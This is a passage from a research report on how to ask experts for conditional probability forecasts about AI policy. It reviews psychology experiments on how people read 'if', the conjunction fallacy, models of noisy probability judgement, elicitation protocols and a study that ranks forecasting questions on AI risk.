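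De Finetti's solution was to add a third truth value, modelled on the called-off bet. "If A, then B" is true when both happen, false when A happens without B, and void when A doesn't happen. In the running example it is true in 20 futures, false in 20 and void in 60. If we take its probability to be the chance that it is true given that it isn't void, we get 20 out of 40, or 0.5. Cantwell (2006), in *Indicative conditionals*, uses the same truth conditions to explain Adams's thesis.

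This works well for a single conditional but causes trouble when a conditional is joined to another statement. In "if there is a declaration the US will pass the law, and if there isn't, it won't", one half is always void, so the whole could never be true, although many sentences of this form surely are. Wolfgang Schwarz considers the obvious repair of calling the whole true when one half is true and the other is void. But then "two and two make four, and if there is a declaration the US will pass the law" is true in all 60 futures without a declaration as well as the 20 with both events. Its probability is 0.8, the same as the material conditional's, although adding a piece of arithmetic shouldn't change the probability.

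The expert can state and defend P(B given A) on any of these views. The dispute is over whether it is also the probability that some statement is true. A survey designer can avoid this dispute by asking how likely B is, supposing A, rather than how likely "if A, then B" is to be true.

### What people answer

In *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) reported three experiments in which they told participants how often each of four cases occurred (p with q, p without q, q without p, and neither) and asked for the probability of "if p then q". Half of the participants used the conditional probability of q given p, and most of the others used the joint probability of p and q. From these results, the researchers rejected the material reading.

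In *The Meaning(s) of “If”*, Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003) described packs of 2,000 imaginary cards, each with an A or a B printed in red or blue. They varied how many cards had an A and what share of the As were red, so that the three readings would give different answers.

| Pack | Red A | Blue A | Red B | Blue B | Conditional | Joint | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many As, mostly red | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
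| Many As, half red | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Few As, mostly red | 90 | 10 | 950 | 950 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.995 |
| Few As, half red | 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In one experiment, 61 high-school students judged all four packs, and in another, 2,255 people on the web judged one pack each. Participants first gave the probability that a card with an A on it was red. Then they imagined drawing ten cards at random and estimated how likely it was that "If a card has an A, then it is red" was true of those ten. Their estimates depended mainly on the share of As that were red, as the conditional reading predicts. In the web experiment, 52% gave the if-statement exactly the same probability as their answer to the first question, 10% gave it exactly the joint probability, and 38% gave it some other probability.

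The researchers worried that asking many probability questions might push people towards the conditional reading, so they asked another 2,198 people only whether the if-statement was true or false. About 20% called it true when most of the As were red, and 10 to 12% when half were. If people used the material reading, they should call the statement true equally often for the pack with few As, half of them red, and the pack with many As, mostly red, since the table gives both a probability of 0.95. But 12% called it true for the first pack and 21% for the second.

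The ten-card draw is a weakness in the design. Strictly, the statement is true of ten cards only if none of them is a blue A, which is more likely when the pack has few As. Respondents gave slightly higher estimates for packs with many As, so it doesn't look as though many of them reasoned this way. Wang et al. (2022) distinguish conditionals about a single case from general ones, and note that Evans and colleagues tested only the single-case kind. A policy forecast concerns one declaration and one law, so the experiments by Evans and colleagues are the closer model. A larger minority of respondents in those experiments gave the joint probability.

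Some of that minority do seem to treat a conditional as a conjunction. Oberauer, Geiger and colleagues (2007), in *Two meanings of “if”?*, ruled out two other explanations of the pattern. On Oberauer and Wilhelm's account, such people picture the cases with both events but never limit the comparison to cases in which the condition holds. In the running example, they would take the 20 futures out of all 100 instead of out of the 40. Over and Evans (2003), in *The probability of conditionals*, trace both kinds of answer to a two-stage Ramsey test.

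A minority like this could distort a survey. Suppose 100 respondents all share the expert's beliefs, but 60 use the conditional reading and answer 0.5, while 40 use the joint reading and answer 0.2. Their mean answer is 0.38, even though they all agree about AI and Congress. If they all came to think a declaration was only 10% likely, the joint readers' answer would drop to 0.05 and the mean to 0.32, and an official might wrongly conclude that the experts had become less confident that Congress would act. The median would stay at 0.5, which is a reason to prefer it here, although it would also move if enough respondents used the joint reading.

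Oberauer and Wilhelm also asked how much people would stake to win 100 marks if the statement was true. Hardly anyone would stake more than 100 marks, which implies a probability of no more than 0.5, even for packs in which 90% of the As were red. They attributed this to people's dislike of losses. Betting worked less well than asking people directly as a way of finding out how they read "if", even though betting prices may define probabilities in de Finetti's theory.

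Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2007), in *The probability of causal conditionals*, tested conditionals about real-world cause and effect rather than cards, such as the claim that traffic congestion will improve if petrol becomes more expensive. The conditional probability was by far the strongest predictor of participants' judgments of how probable these conditionals were. "If a developer makes the declaration, Congress will pass a law" is also a conditional about real-world cause and effect.

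### Conditions that make no difference

Over and colleagues seem to have used only conditions that make the outcome more likely, such as higher petrol prices. Two of Oberauer and Wilhelm's four packs were also of this kind, but in the other two, half of the As and half of the Bs were red, so an A made no difference to the chance of red. *The relevance effect and conditionals* (Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer, 2016) compared conditions that raised the outcome's chance with conditions that left it alone or lowered it. According to Sikorski, the probability people gave the if-statement followed the conditional probability when the condition raised the outcome's chance, but was much lower than the conditional probability otherwise. Several later experiments with other designs also suggest that the Equation fails when the condition doesn't raise the outcome's chance. Sikorski gives the example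 of a man whose habits are so healthy that he has a 99% chance of avoiding lung cancer even if he smokes. Few people would accept "if he smokes, he will not develop lung cancer", although the Ramsey test gives it a probability of 99%.

One measure of relevance is P(B given A) minus P(B given not A), which is 0.4 in the running example (0.5 − 0.1). Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2017), in *Relevance and Reason Relations*, found that this measure was a better predictor than P(B given A) minus P(B) of how relevant people felt a condition to be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the new Congress will pass a licensing law, whether or not anyone makes a declaration. Her conditional probability is 0.7 and the relevance is zero. If asked how likely it is that "if there is a declaration, there will be a law", she might say 0.4, because the sentence suggests that the declaration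 would bring the law about, which she doesn't believe. An official who compared this with her 0.7 for the law itself would think she expected a declaration to hurt the law's chances.

Every conditional pair has this problem unless the condition is irrelevant to the outcome. If a declaration raises the chance of a law, the absence of a declaration must lower it, so one half of the pair has a condition that counts against the outcome. In the running example, that half is "if there is no declaration, the US will pass the law", with a conditional probability of 0.1. People who judge it as a statement may give it an even lower probability, and the gap between the two halves will then exaggerate the effect of a declaration.

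Researchers disagree about why relevance matters. The philosopher Igor Douven proposed in 2008 that a conditional is acceptable only if P(B given A) is high and also higher than P(B). He and Sara Verbrugge found in 2012 that this predicted people's judgements better than a high conditional probability alone did, and a 2017 study by other researchers replicated the result. Crupi and Iacona go further in *The Evidential Conditional*, where a conditional is true if and only if its antecedent supports its consequent. Defenders of the Equation can reply that a speaker only implies this support. Sikorski describes a 2019 study in which Skovgaard-Olsen and others tested three ways a speaker might imply it, and the results did not clearly favour any of them. The researchers still thought that "if" probably suggests support by convention, much as "but" suggests a contrast.

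Sikorski concludes that the evidence doesn't support the Equation in general, though a version restricted to conditions that raise the outcome's chance would fit all the experiments he reviews. Research has since moved towards causes. *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* (2025) examines how people's view of a cause's strength affects their use of conditionals in reasoning, explanation and decisions. Its authors believed nobody had tested this relation directly.

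### Wording the question

For a survey of AI experts, the choice is roughly between three wordings.

| Wording | What it asks the respondent to judge |
|---|---|
| "How likely is a law if there is a declaration?" | The law, among futures with a declaration |
| "How likely is it that if there is a declaration, there will be a law?" | A whole if-statement |
| "Imagine that there is a declaration. How likely is a law?" | The law, after a Ramsey test |

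There is a grammatical reason to think people are answering "How likely is a law if there is a declaration?" rather than judging the probability of an if-statement. On a theory associated with the linguist Angelika Kratzer, an if-clause restricts another expression in the sentence. Here it restricts "how likely" to the futures with a declaration, which gives the conditional probability without a statement A→B.

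The experiments also favour asking for the conditional probability directly. Oberauer and Wilhelm asked about a card that "happens to have an A" as well as about the if-statement, and people gave the if-statement lower estimates on average in every pack except the one with many As, half of them red. The true gap between the wordings could be larger, because everyone answered the direct question first and some of the 52% whose answers matched may only have been repeating a number. Their wording also isn't quite that of a policy survey. The relevance experiments support asking directly too, since people rated the if-statement well below the conditional probability whenever the condition didn't make the outcome more likely.

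Oberauer and Wilhelm did not test the wording "imagine that there is a declaration". In theory it should work, because it tells people to do what Ramsey described and contains no "if" to misread. But people may imagine one particular declaration, probably an alarming one, and estimate the chance of a law after that one. The expert's 0.5 also covers dull declarations made during an election campaign.

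To check how respondents understood an if-statement, a designer can also ask them how probable its opposite is, "if there is a declaration, there will be no law". Ramsey noted that the two are in a sense contradictories, so on the conditional reading their probabilities add up to 1. On the joint reading they add up to P(A), and on the material reading to 2 minus P(A). With the expert's beliefs, the totals would be 1, 0.4 and 1.6, which are far enough apart to distinguish even if respondents round a good deal or answer carelessly.

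## Do people's conditional estimates match their joint estimates?

An expert who reads "if" as the survey designer intended can still give a joint probability that doesn't equal the product of their other two answers. The expert in the running example gave 0.4 for a declaration, 0.5 for a law given a declaration, and 0.3 for both, although the first two multiply to 0.2. In laboratory studies, ordinary respondents also tend to give joint probabilities that are too high for their other answers. The classic demonstration with political events used professional forecasters.

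### The forecasters in Istanbul

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a survey of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts working for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. Everyone answered on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

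A joint probability can't be higher than the probability of either event alone, so the second estimate should have been no higher than the first. It was more than three times as high. The forecasters also judged a pair of events about oil, and 245 students judged a pair about floods. The averages below are geometric means, which suit answers that vary widely in size.

| Who | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
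|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US-Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall: 0.36% |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

No forecaster in Istanbul answered both versions of a question, so the inconsistency was between groups, not within any one person's estimates. An innocent explanation is that the longer question reminded people of a route to the outcome that those given the shorter one had to think of themselves. Tversky and Kahneman regard seeing only one version as the realistic case, because analysts usually concentrate on one target event and aren't prompted to compare it with a broader or narrower one. Similarly, a panel that estimates the chance of an AI licensing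 law without being reminded of declarations could give a lower figure than a panel that estimates the chance of both a declaration and a law.

The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than how likely the cause and effect are together. A forecaster might think an invasion very unlikely but a break in relations quite likely if the invasion happened. On this account, the higher conditional estimate acts as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls her joint estimate upwards, even though she doesn't confuse the two questions.

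The Istanbul study couldn't test this because nobody in it estimated the conditional, but another experiment came closer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of the students, and those students put the second at 45% on average. A different group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. If those in the first group had simply answered the conditional question by mistake, their average should have been about 59%. The expert's 0.3 also falls where an anchored answer would, between the 0.2 that her beliefs imply and her conditional estimate of 0.5.

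A further test removed the causal link between the two events. When 115 students compared "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" with the statement that he has had one and is over 55, 58% chose the second as more probable. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr. G., the share fell to 29%. This matters for AI policy because survey designers choose a threshold event because it might bring about the response.

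### Did people misunderstand the question?

One objection is that people read the shorter option as excluding the other event. If they take "a break in relations" to mean "a break without an invasion", they can reasonably judge it less likely than a break with one. This reading is hard to believe in Istanbul, because the forecasters who judged the break alone never saw the invasion. It is more plausible when people see both options together, as they did in the researchers' best-known problem, about a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda. There, 85% of 142 students thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

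Tversky and Kahneman tried several wordings to rule this reading out. When the shorter option described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still rated the longer option higher. They also asked doctors to rank symptoms by the probability that a patient would have them, and reminded them that a patient could have more than one. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one above the rare one alone. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had taken a single symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, and two said they had taken it to be the only one.

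The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also objected that the rules of probability don't clearly apply to one-off events, and that the errors largely disappear when people count cases. Tversky and Kahneman's own data support his point about counting. When they asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of what percentage, the share of students making the error fell from 65% to 25%. Asking first for the share of men over 55 lowered the error rate to 31%, and doing both lowered it to 11%.

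Counting is harder to apply to a single event, such as Congress passing a law. A designer can ask an expert to imagine 100 futures, as in the table at the start of the running example, but the expert has to invent the futures before counting them. The first part of Gigerenzer's objection is also too strong for this report's purpose. If probability rules don't apply to estimates of one-off events, no if-then forecast about AI policy could be incoherent, and an official would have no basis for combining these forecasts.

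Ralph Hertwig, sometimes writing with Gigerenzer, attributed the error to the wording. People may take "probable" to mean "plausible", and "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who belongs to either group. Tversky and Kahneman had already tested whether the word "probable" was responsible by offering students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up on a die. The question never mentioned probability, yet 65% of those playing for real money chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter one on offer also won. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, to settle the dispute over counting and the word "and". Asking for counts did not remove the error by itself, but the error disappeared when the researchers used Hertwig's clearer wordings and also dropped the filler items from the list. The two sides interpreted the result differently.

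Statistical training seems to help when the comparison is obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating-scale version of the Linda problem. But when the comparison was hidden among other items, about 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it, as did a similar share of beginners. An AI policy expert who would never rank a joint event above one of its parts when both questions are on the same page might still do so when they are some pages apart.

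### Asking for all three

A joint estimate can also fall within its limits and still break the product rule, as 0.25 would for the expert. Tversky and Kahneman summarise earlier studies in which people's joint estimates were generally higher than the probability of one event multiplied by the conditional probability of the other.

Management researchers studied this because decision analysts often build forecasts from conditional probabilities. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that people gave significantly fewer inconsistent answers when they had a joint probability table to fill in, like the one that sorts the expert's 100 futures by declaration and law. The table helps partly because someone who has put 20 futures in one cell and 20 in the next can see that the row holds 40. Moskowitz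 and Sarin also argued that analysts need to ask only for conditionals with a single condition, such as a law given a declaration, because probabilities with several conditions are robust to those answers. That would save much work in a long scenario tree.

*On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) reports the most direct test of how people arrive at a conditional estimate. The researchers tested whether people mentally divide the joint probability by the probability of the condition. They showed Princeton students sets of 20 coloured shapes on a screen, too briefly to count. On separate trials, the students estimated how likely a shape was to be, for example, red, a red square, or a square assuming that it was red. They saw each set several times, apparently without noticing, so they had no reason to make their answers match.

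In a second experiment, 45 students also estimated the share of shapes that met the condition without the outcome, such as red shapes that weren't squares. The researchers could then calculate the conditional in two ways, dividing the estimate for "red square" either by the estimate for "red" or by the sum of the estimates for "red square" and "red but not square". Both divisors describe the same shapes, so coherent students would have given the same answer either way.

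In a third experiment, 557 members of the public each judged 12 statements about future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 if NASA merged with the European Space Agency by 2030. No one judged more than one statement about the same pair of events.

| What people judged | True conditional | Stated conditional | Both ÷ condition | Both ÷ (both + condition without outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
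| Shapes, low | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Shapes, medium | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Shapes, high | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Future events | Unknown | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

People's stated conditionals for the shapes were close to the truth, but dividing their joint estimates by their estimates for the condition alone gave values that were far too high, including some impossible ones above 1. A ratio of two noisy estimates can be too high by chance, so the researchers also compared the ratio with the student's stated conditional in each trial. The ratio was higher in about 80% of trials.

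The fourth column shows that the joint estimate is only part of the problem. For future events, people on average gave the condition a probability of 0.46, the condition with the outcome 0.43, and the condition without the outcome 0.42. The last two should add up to the first, but they total 0.85. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a description of two events brings more supporting thoughts to mind than a description of one.

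Different people answered each question, but averaging their answers can't explain this mismatch, because in any coherent group the averages of the two parts must add up to the average of the whole. Combining answers did cause the mismatch in the medians of the three coherent forecasters, and averaging could also explain a mismatch between an average conditional and a ratio of averages.

Suppose the expert, like these respondents, gives 0.3 to a declaration with a law and 0.3 to a declaration without one. Those estimates add up to a 0.6 chance of a declaration, though she first said 0.4. Her conditional of 0.5 matches them, since 0.3 out of 0.6 is 0.5, so only her 0.4 conflicts with them.

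It seems better for survey designers to ask for the conditional directly than to divide a joint estimate by the estimate for the condition. Division hides any incoherence, and in the future-events experiment it gave about twice the conditional that people stated. For a joint probability, multiplying P(A) by a stated P(B given A) is probably safer than asking for the joint directly, although errors in both estimates carry over into the product. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives an expression for the random error in such a product from the characteristics of the component estimates, which allows a comparison with asking directly.

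### Noise and small samples

The statistician Dennis Lindley told Tversky and Kahneman that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". They disagreed, doubting that people hold coherent beliefs and merely report them badly. Two later theories are closer to Lindley's view, and both make numerical predictions about how far a joint estimate will exceed the product.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts set out the first theory in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). They propose that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, as probability theory recommends, but that they misread some cases at random. Suppose the expert misreads one future in five. She recognises 32 of the 40 futures with a declaration and wrongly counts 12 of the 60 others, for a total of 44. She recognises 16 of the 20 futures with both a declaration and a law and wrongly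 counts 16 of the 80 others, for a total of 32. Her estimate for a declaration rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, but her joint estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.32.

If *d* is the chance of misreading a case, the average estimate of a probability P is (1 − 2*d*) × P + *d*. Misreading therefore pulls average estimates towards 0.5, and the effect is largest for probabilities furthest from 0.5. Joint probabilities are usually lower than the probabilities of their parts, so misreading tends to raise them more.

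Estimating the conditional takes an extra step, because the expert must first pick out the futures that she reads as containing a declaration and then count the laws among them. Of the 44 she picks, 12 contain no declaration, and laws are rarer in those, so her conditional estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The model's average joint estimate exceeds the product by between *d*² and *d*(1 − *d*), depending on the events, and the midpoint of that range is *d*/2.

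Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, tested these predictions on 60 Dublin students, who estimated the chances of different weather on a random day in Ireland. They measured *d* with sums in which the parts of an event should add up to the whole, like the one Zhao and colleagues' respondents got wrong. On average these sums were out by about 0.24. The joint estimates exceeded the products by about 0.12, half as much, as the model predicts. Bayes' rule held almost exactly on average, because in this model the errors on its two sides cancel out.

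The second theory, from *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020), leaves out the misreading. People still draw a sample of remembered or imagined cases, but they know that a small sample can mislead, so they make their estimates less extreme. In a simple version, they add one imaginary case in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. If the expert imagines three declarations and a law follows all three, she answers 0.8 (4 out of 5) instead of 1. If no law follows any of them, she answers 0.2 instead of 0.

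A person who does this with samples of three gives the same average answers for single and joint events as a person who misreads one case in five. The theories differ on conditionals. In the sampling theory, the expert imagines only futures with a declaration, so futures without one don't affect her answer, which stays at 0.5 on average.

| | Underlying belief | Noise (one in five misread) | Bayesian sampler (three cases) |
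|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| P(B given A) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(A and B), as stated | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| P(B given not A) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| P(B) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last column is very close to the expert's 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so a person with coherent beliefs could produce her answers. The bookmaker could still take ten cents from her, but in that case her mistake would be in how she turned her beliefs into numbers. Zhu and colleagues also argue that moderation is reasonable. Someone who draws a fresh small sample for each question will be incoherent anyway, and moderating each answer makes it more accurate on average, provided that the imaginary cases are a reasonable estimate of how often such events happen.

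The table also suggests that a survey could miss the problem unless it asked about both events together. Under either theory, the expert's answers for P(A), P(B) and the two conditionals satisfy the total probability rule almost perfectly (on the noise theory, 0.44 × 0.43 + 0.56 × 0.29 is 0.35, which matches her P(B) of 0.36 apart from rounding). Her stated conditionals are also too close together. She believes that a declaration raises the chance of a law by 0.4, but the difference between them is 0.24 on the sampling theory and only 0.14 on the noise theory, so an official would underestimate how much she thinks a declaration matters.

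To tell the two theories apart, Zhu and colleagues used pairs of weather descriptions that nearly always go together, such as icy and frosty. For such pairs, the noise theory predicts that several forms of the total probability rule still hold on average, and the sampling theory predicts that they fail in a particular direction. In seven of eight comparisons, the answers of 59 students departed from the rule in the direction the sampling theory predicts. The sampling theory also best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 students. In a second experiment, with less closely linked events, the rule mostly held, and the sampling theory fitted best for 52 of 84 students. When the researchers fitted individual answers instead of averages, the noise theory did as well or better if they assumed that people draw larger samples.

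Neither theory, in its simple form, can explain why most people would rank a joint event above one of its parts. If the same rule pulls every estimate towards 0.5, the average joint estimate still can't exceed the average estimate for the part. Both theories therefore need an extra assumption, either that people misread joint events more often or that they draw fewer cases for them. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, accept a number of Costello and Watts's points but argue that recent experiments contradict Costello and Watts's account of this error.

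The Istanbul answers are also hard to reconcile with both theories. If people misread one case in five, their average estimate of any event should be at least 20%, but the forecasters put a break in relations at 0.14%. That figure is a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average, and this may account for some of the difference, though surely not most of it. The amount of noise found in students judging Irish weather can't simply be applied to experts judging rare events, so the predicted excess of 0.10 or 0.13 is best treated as an illustration for events of middling probability.

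### When the condition comes true

All of these studies asked people to suppose that the condition held. An agency that keeps a conditional forecast on file hopes to use it after the condition has occurred, when the expert will have learned that it holds. Under the usual rule for updating beliefs, if she learns nothing else, her probability for the law should then be the 0.5 on file.

A follow-up study from the Princeton laboratory where Zhao and colleagues worked compared learning a fact with supposing it in three experiments. The first had 40 undergraduates and used decks of 20 cards, each with an animal and a coloured square on one side. Cards suit this comparison because learning a square's colour gives people no other information, whereas hearing of a real declaration would. Across the three experiments, people's answers differed substantially between the two conditions, and supposing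 a fact had a smaller effect than learning it.

If the same holds for policy, conditional forecasts will understate how much experts change their estimates when the event happens. The expert puts the chance of a law at 0.26 before any declaration and at 0.5 on supposing one. If learning of a declaration moved her a quarter further than supposing one, she would say 0.56 on the day, even if she learned nothing else. A bookmaker who knew this could buy a called-off bet on the law from her now for $0.50, then sell her a ticket on the law for $0.56 if a developer made the declaration. If he also sold her, today, a ticket for 1.2 cents that pays three cents if there is a declaration, he would profit whether or not there was one.

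The difference doesn't show which of her answers is the better forecast. Supposing may leave an expert too close to her initial estimate, or a vivid announcement may move her too far from it. But the difference does affect how to interpret a change in someone's forecast. Anyone who in 2025 gave a probability for a US law if OpenAI declared a model Critical could have answered again in September 2026, when OpenAI made that declaration. A higher second answer might reflect politics in the meantime or the details of the announcement, but some of the rise could come from the move from supposing to knowing. An agency that plans around a recorded estimate should ask again when the condition occurs and keep both answers, since only the first was made before the condition occurred.

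### Experts on AI and policy

No published study appears to have asked AI or policy experts for P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) and checked whether their answers agree. The forecasters in Istanbul and the doctors were experts, but nobody asked them for a conditional estimate. In the experiments described here, the people who gave all three estimates were students or members of the public, judging shapes, weather or events outside their field. Published answers from a US-government workshop allow a few calculations, and some researchers have given more weight to experts whose answers are coherent, but neither fills this gap.

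A small survey could test this directly. In the Dublin experiment, the excess of the joint estimate over the product had a standard deviation of about 0.18 across answers. If the excess varied as much among AI experts and averaged 0.1, a survey of about thirty of them would have a good chance of detecting it. Each would need to answer three short questions, spaced far enough apart that the expert wouldn't simply multiply earlier answers.

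## How are if-then forecasts and scenario trees drawn from experts?

An expert on Congress probably doesn't have a number in mind for the chance that a licensing law would pass after a declaration. She works one out when asked, and earlier questions can change her answer. Researchers' methods range from three short questions to an hour-long interview followed by months of work on the answers.

### Pairs, scenarios and workshops

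The simplest procedure asks for a conditional pair.

1. The researcher fixes the definitions and dates of A and B.
2. The expert estimates the chance of a declaration.
3. She imagines that a developer has made the declaration, and estimates the chance of a law.
4. She imagines that the deadline has passed without a declaration, and estimates it again.
5. The researcher works out the P(B) that her answers imply, which is 0.26 in the running example, and she revises anything that now looks wrong to her.

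An expert may revise her forecast after seeing what her conditional estimates imply. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forecaster starts by giving an event a 10% chance. He then estimates the chance of a related event, and the chance of the first event if the related event does or does not happen. These estimates imply a 13% chance of the first event. The post treats the new figure as a clearer version of his opinion, which is plausible if the related event reminded him of something he had overlooked. But both the noise theory and the sampling theory predict that people overstate small probabilities, so the extra three percentage points might also come from errors in his conditional estimates.

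A scenario survey replaces the single condition with several descriptions of the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that develops forecasting methods, uses this approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Panelists read about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reproduces the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, but rarely solves hard research problems. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Researchers can then ask how likely each scenario is, and how likely a law is in each. If the scenarios don't overlap and cover every possibility, the total probability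 rule works as it does for a pair, with three terms instead of two. But each scenario combines many developments, so researchers can't tell whether someone who expects a law under rapid progress is thinking of lost jobs, cyberattacks or a new weapon.

A common workshop format is the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018. Each expert reads about the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss why they differ, what the question means and what evidence some of them have missed. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. The experts don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to go along with the most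 senior person in the room.

The second round can make an expert's coherent forecasts incoherent. Suppose the discussion persuades the expert in the running example that a declaration is 60% likely, and she changes only that answer. Her two conditional forecasts now imply a 34% chance of a law, but she still has 26% on her form. A facilitator who uses the protocol for if-then questions should let experts revise all the linked answers together.

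### From interviews to questions

All these procedures assume that somebody already knows which condition to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find good conditions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding forecasting record. The interviews were about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

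An interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event had happened. The interviewer recorded the event as a node on a diagram of the tree and repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070, or for earlier years if the interviewee expected AI to advance quickly. The researchers offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the most valuable questions.

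Most of the ideas were too vague to judge true or false, so a team of question writers turned them into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had imagined AI locking many people out of an important administrative system, followed by an inadequate response such as "security theater". The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of several specific things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. The question leaves out the response, the part that made the idea an if-then question about policy.

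Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used the results to choose a short list for a longer survey, which gave the superforecasters about 20 minutes per question. Eleven worried experts, most of them short of time, each answered a few randomly chosen questions.

### How much would an answer change her mind?

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn about a final question, U, from the answer to an earlier one, C. They compare her probability for U now with her probability after each possible answer, and weight each change by the chance of that answer:

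VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

In the running example, C is the declaration and U is the law. The law has a probability of 0.26 before anyone knows whether there will be a declaration. The calculation below uses base-2 logarithms.

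| Answer to C | Chance | Probability of the law afterwards | Distance from 0.26 | Chance × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.076 |
| No declaration | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.15 |

Finding out for certain whether the law passes would score 0.83 on the same scale, the most she could learn. The declaration question is therefore worth about 18% of the maximum, and the researchers mainly report this percentage. Rare events score low even if they would change her forecast greatly. If a disaster with a 1% chance would raise her probability of a law to 0.95, asking about it would be worth only about 2% of the maximum.

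Incoherent answers can distort the score. Suppose someone gives U a 10% chance, then gives it 13% if C happens and 13% if C doesn't. Her last two answers imply that C is irrelevant to U, but the formula would still give C 1.4% of the maximum score. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* defends counting such inconsistencies, because if thinking about C changed her mind about U, then C was informative. But being asked about C is what changed her forecast, and finding out whether C happens wouldn't change it further, so a planner who wants indicators to watch shouldn't count this change.

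McCaslin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only for P(U), P(C) and P(U given C). P(U given not C) then follows from the total probability rule, so the four numbers always fit together. Their survey rejected an answer only if it implied that C and U together were more likely than U alone. Even so, they report that the superforecasters often failed this test at first and had to revise. Because the superforecasters had excellent records, this is some evidence that experience in forecasting doesn't prevent the conjunction errors that Tversky and Kahneman found in Istanbul.

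### Which questions won

The table shows the average percentage of the maximum for the highest-scoring questions in each group.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
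| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy AI investment, poor prospects for safety and little political attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No general AI that passes tests of whether it does what people intend | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

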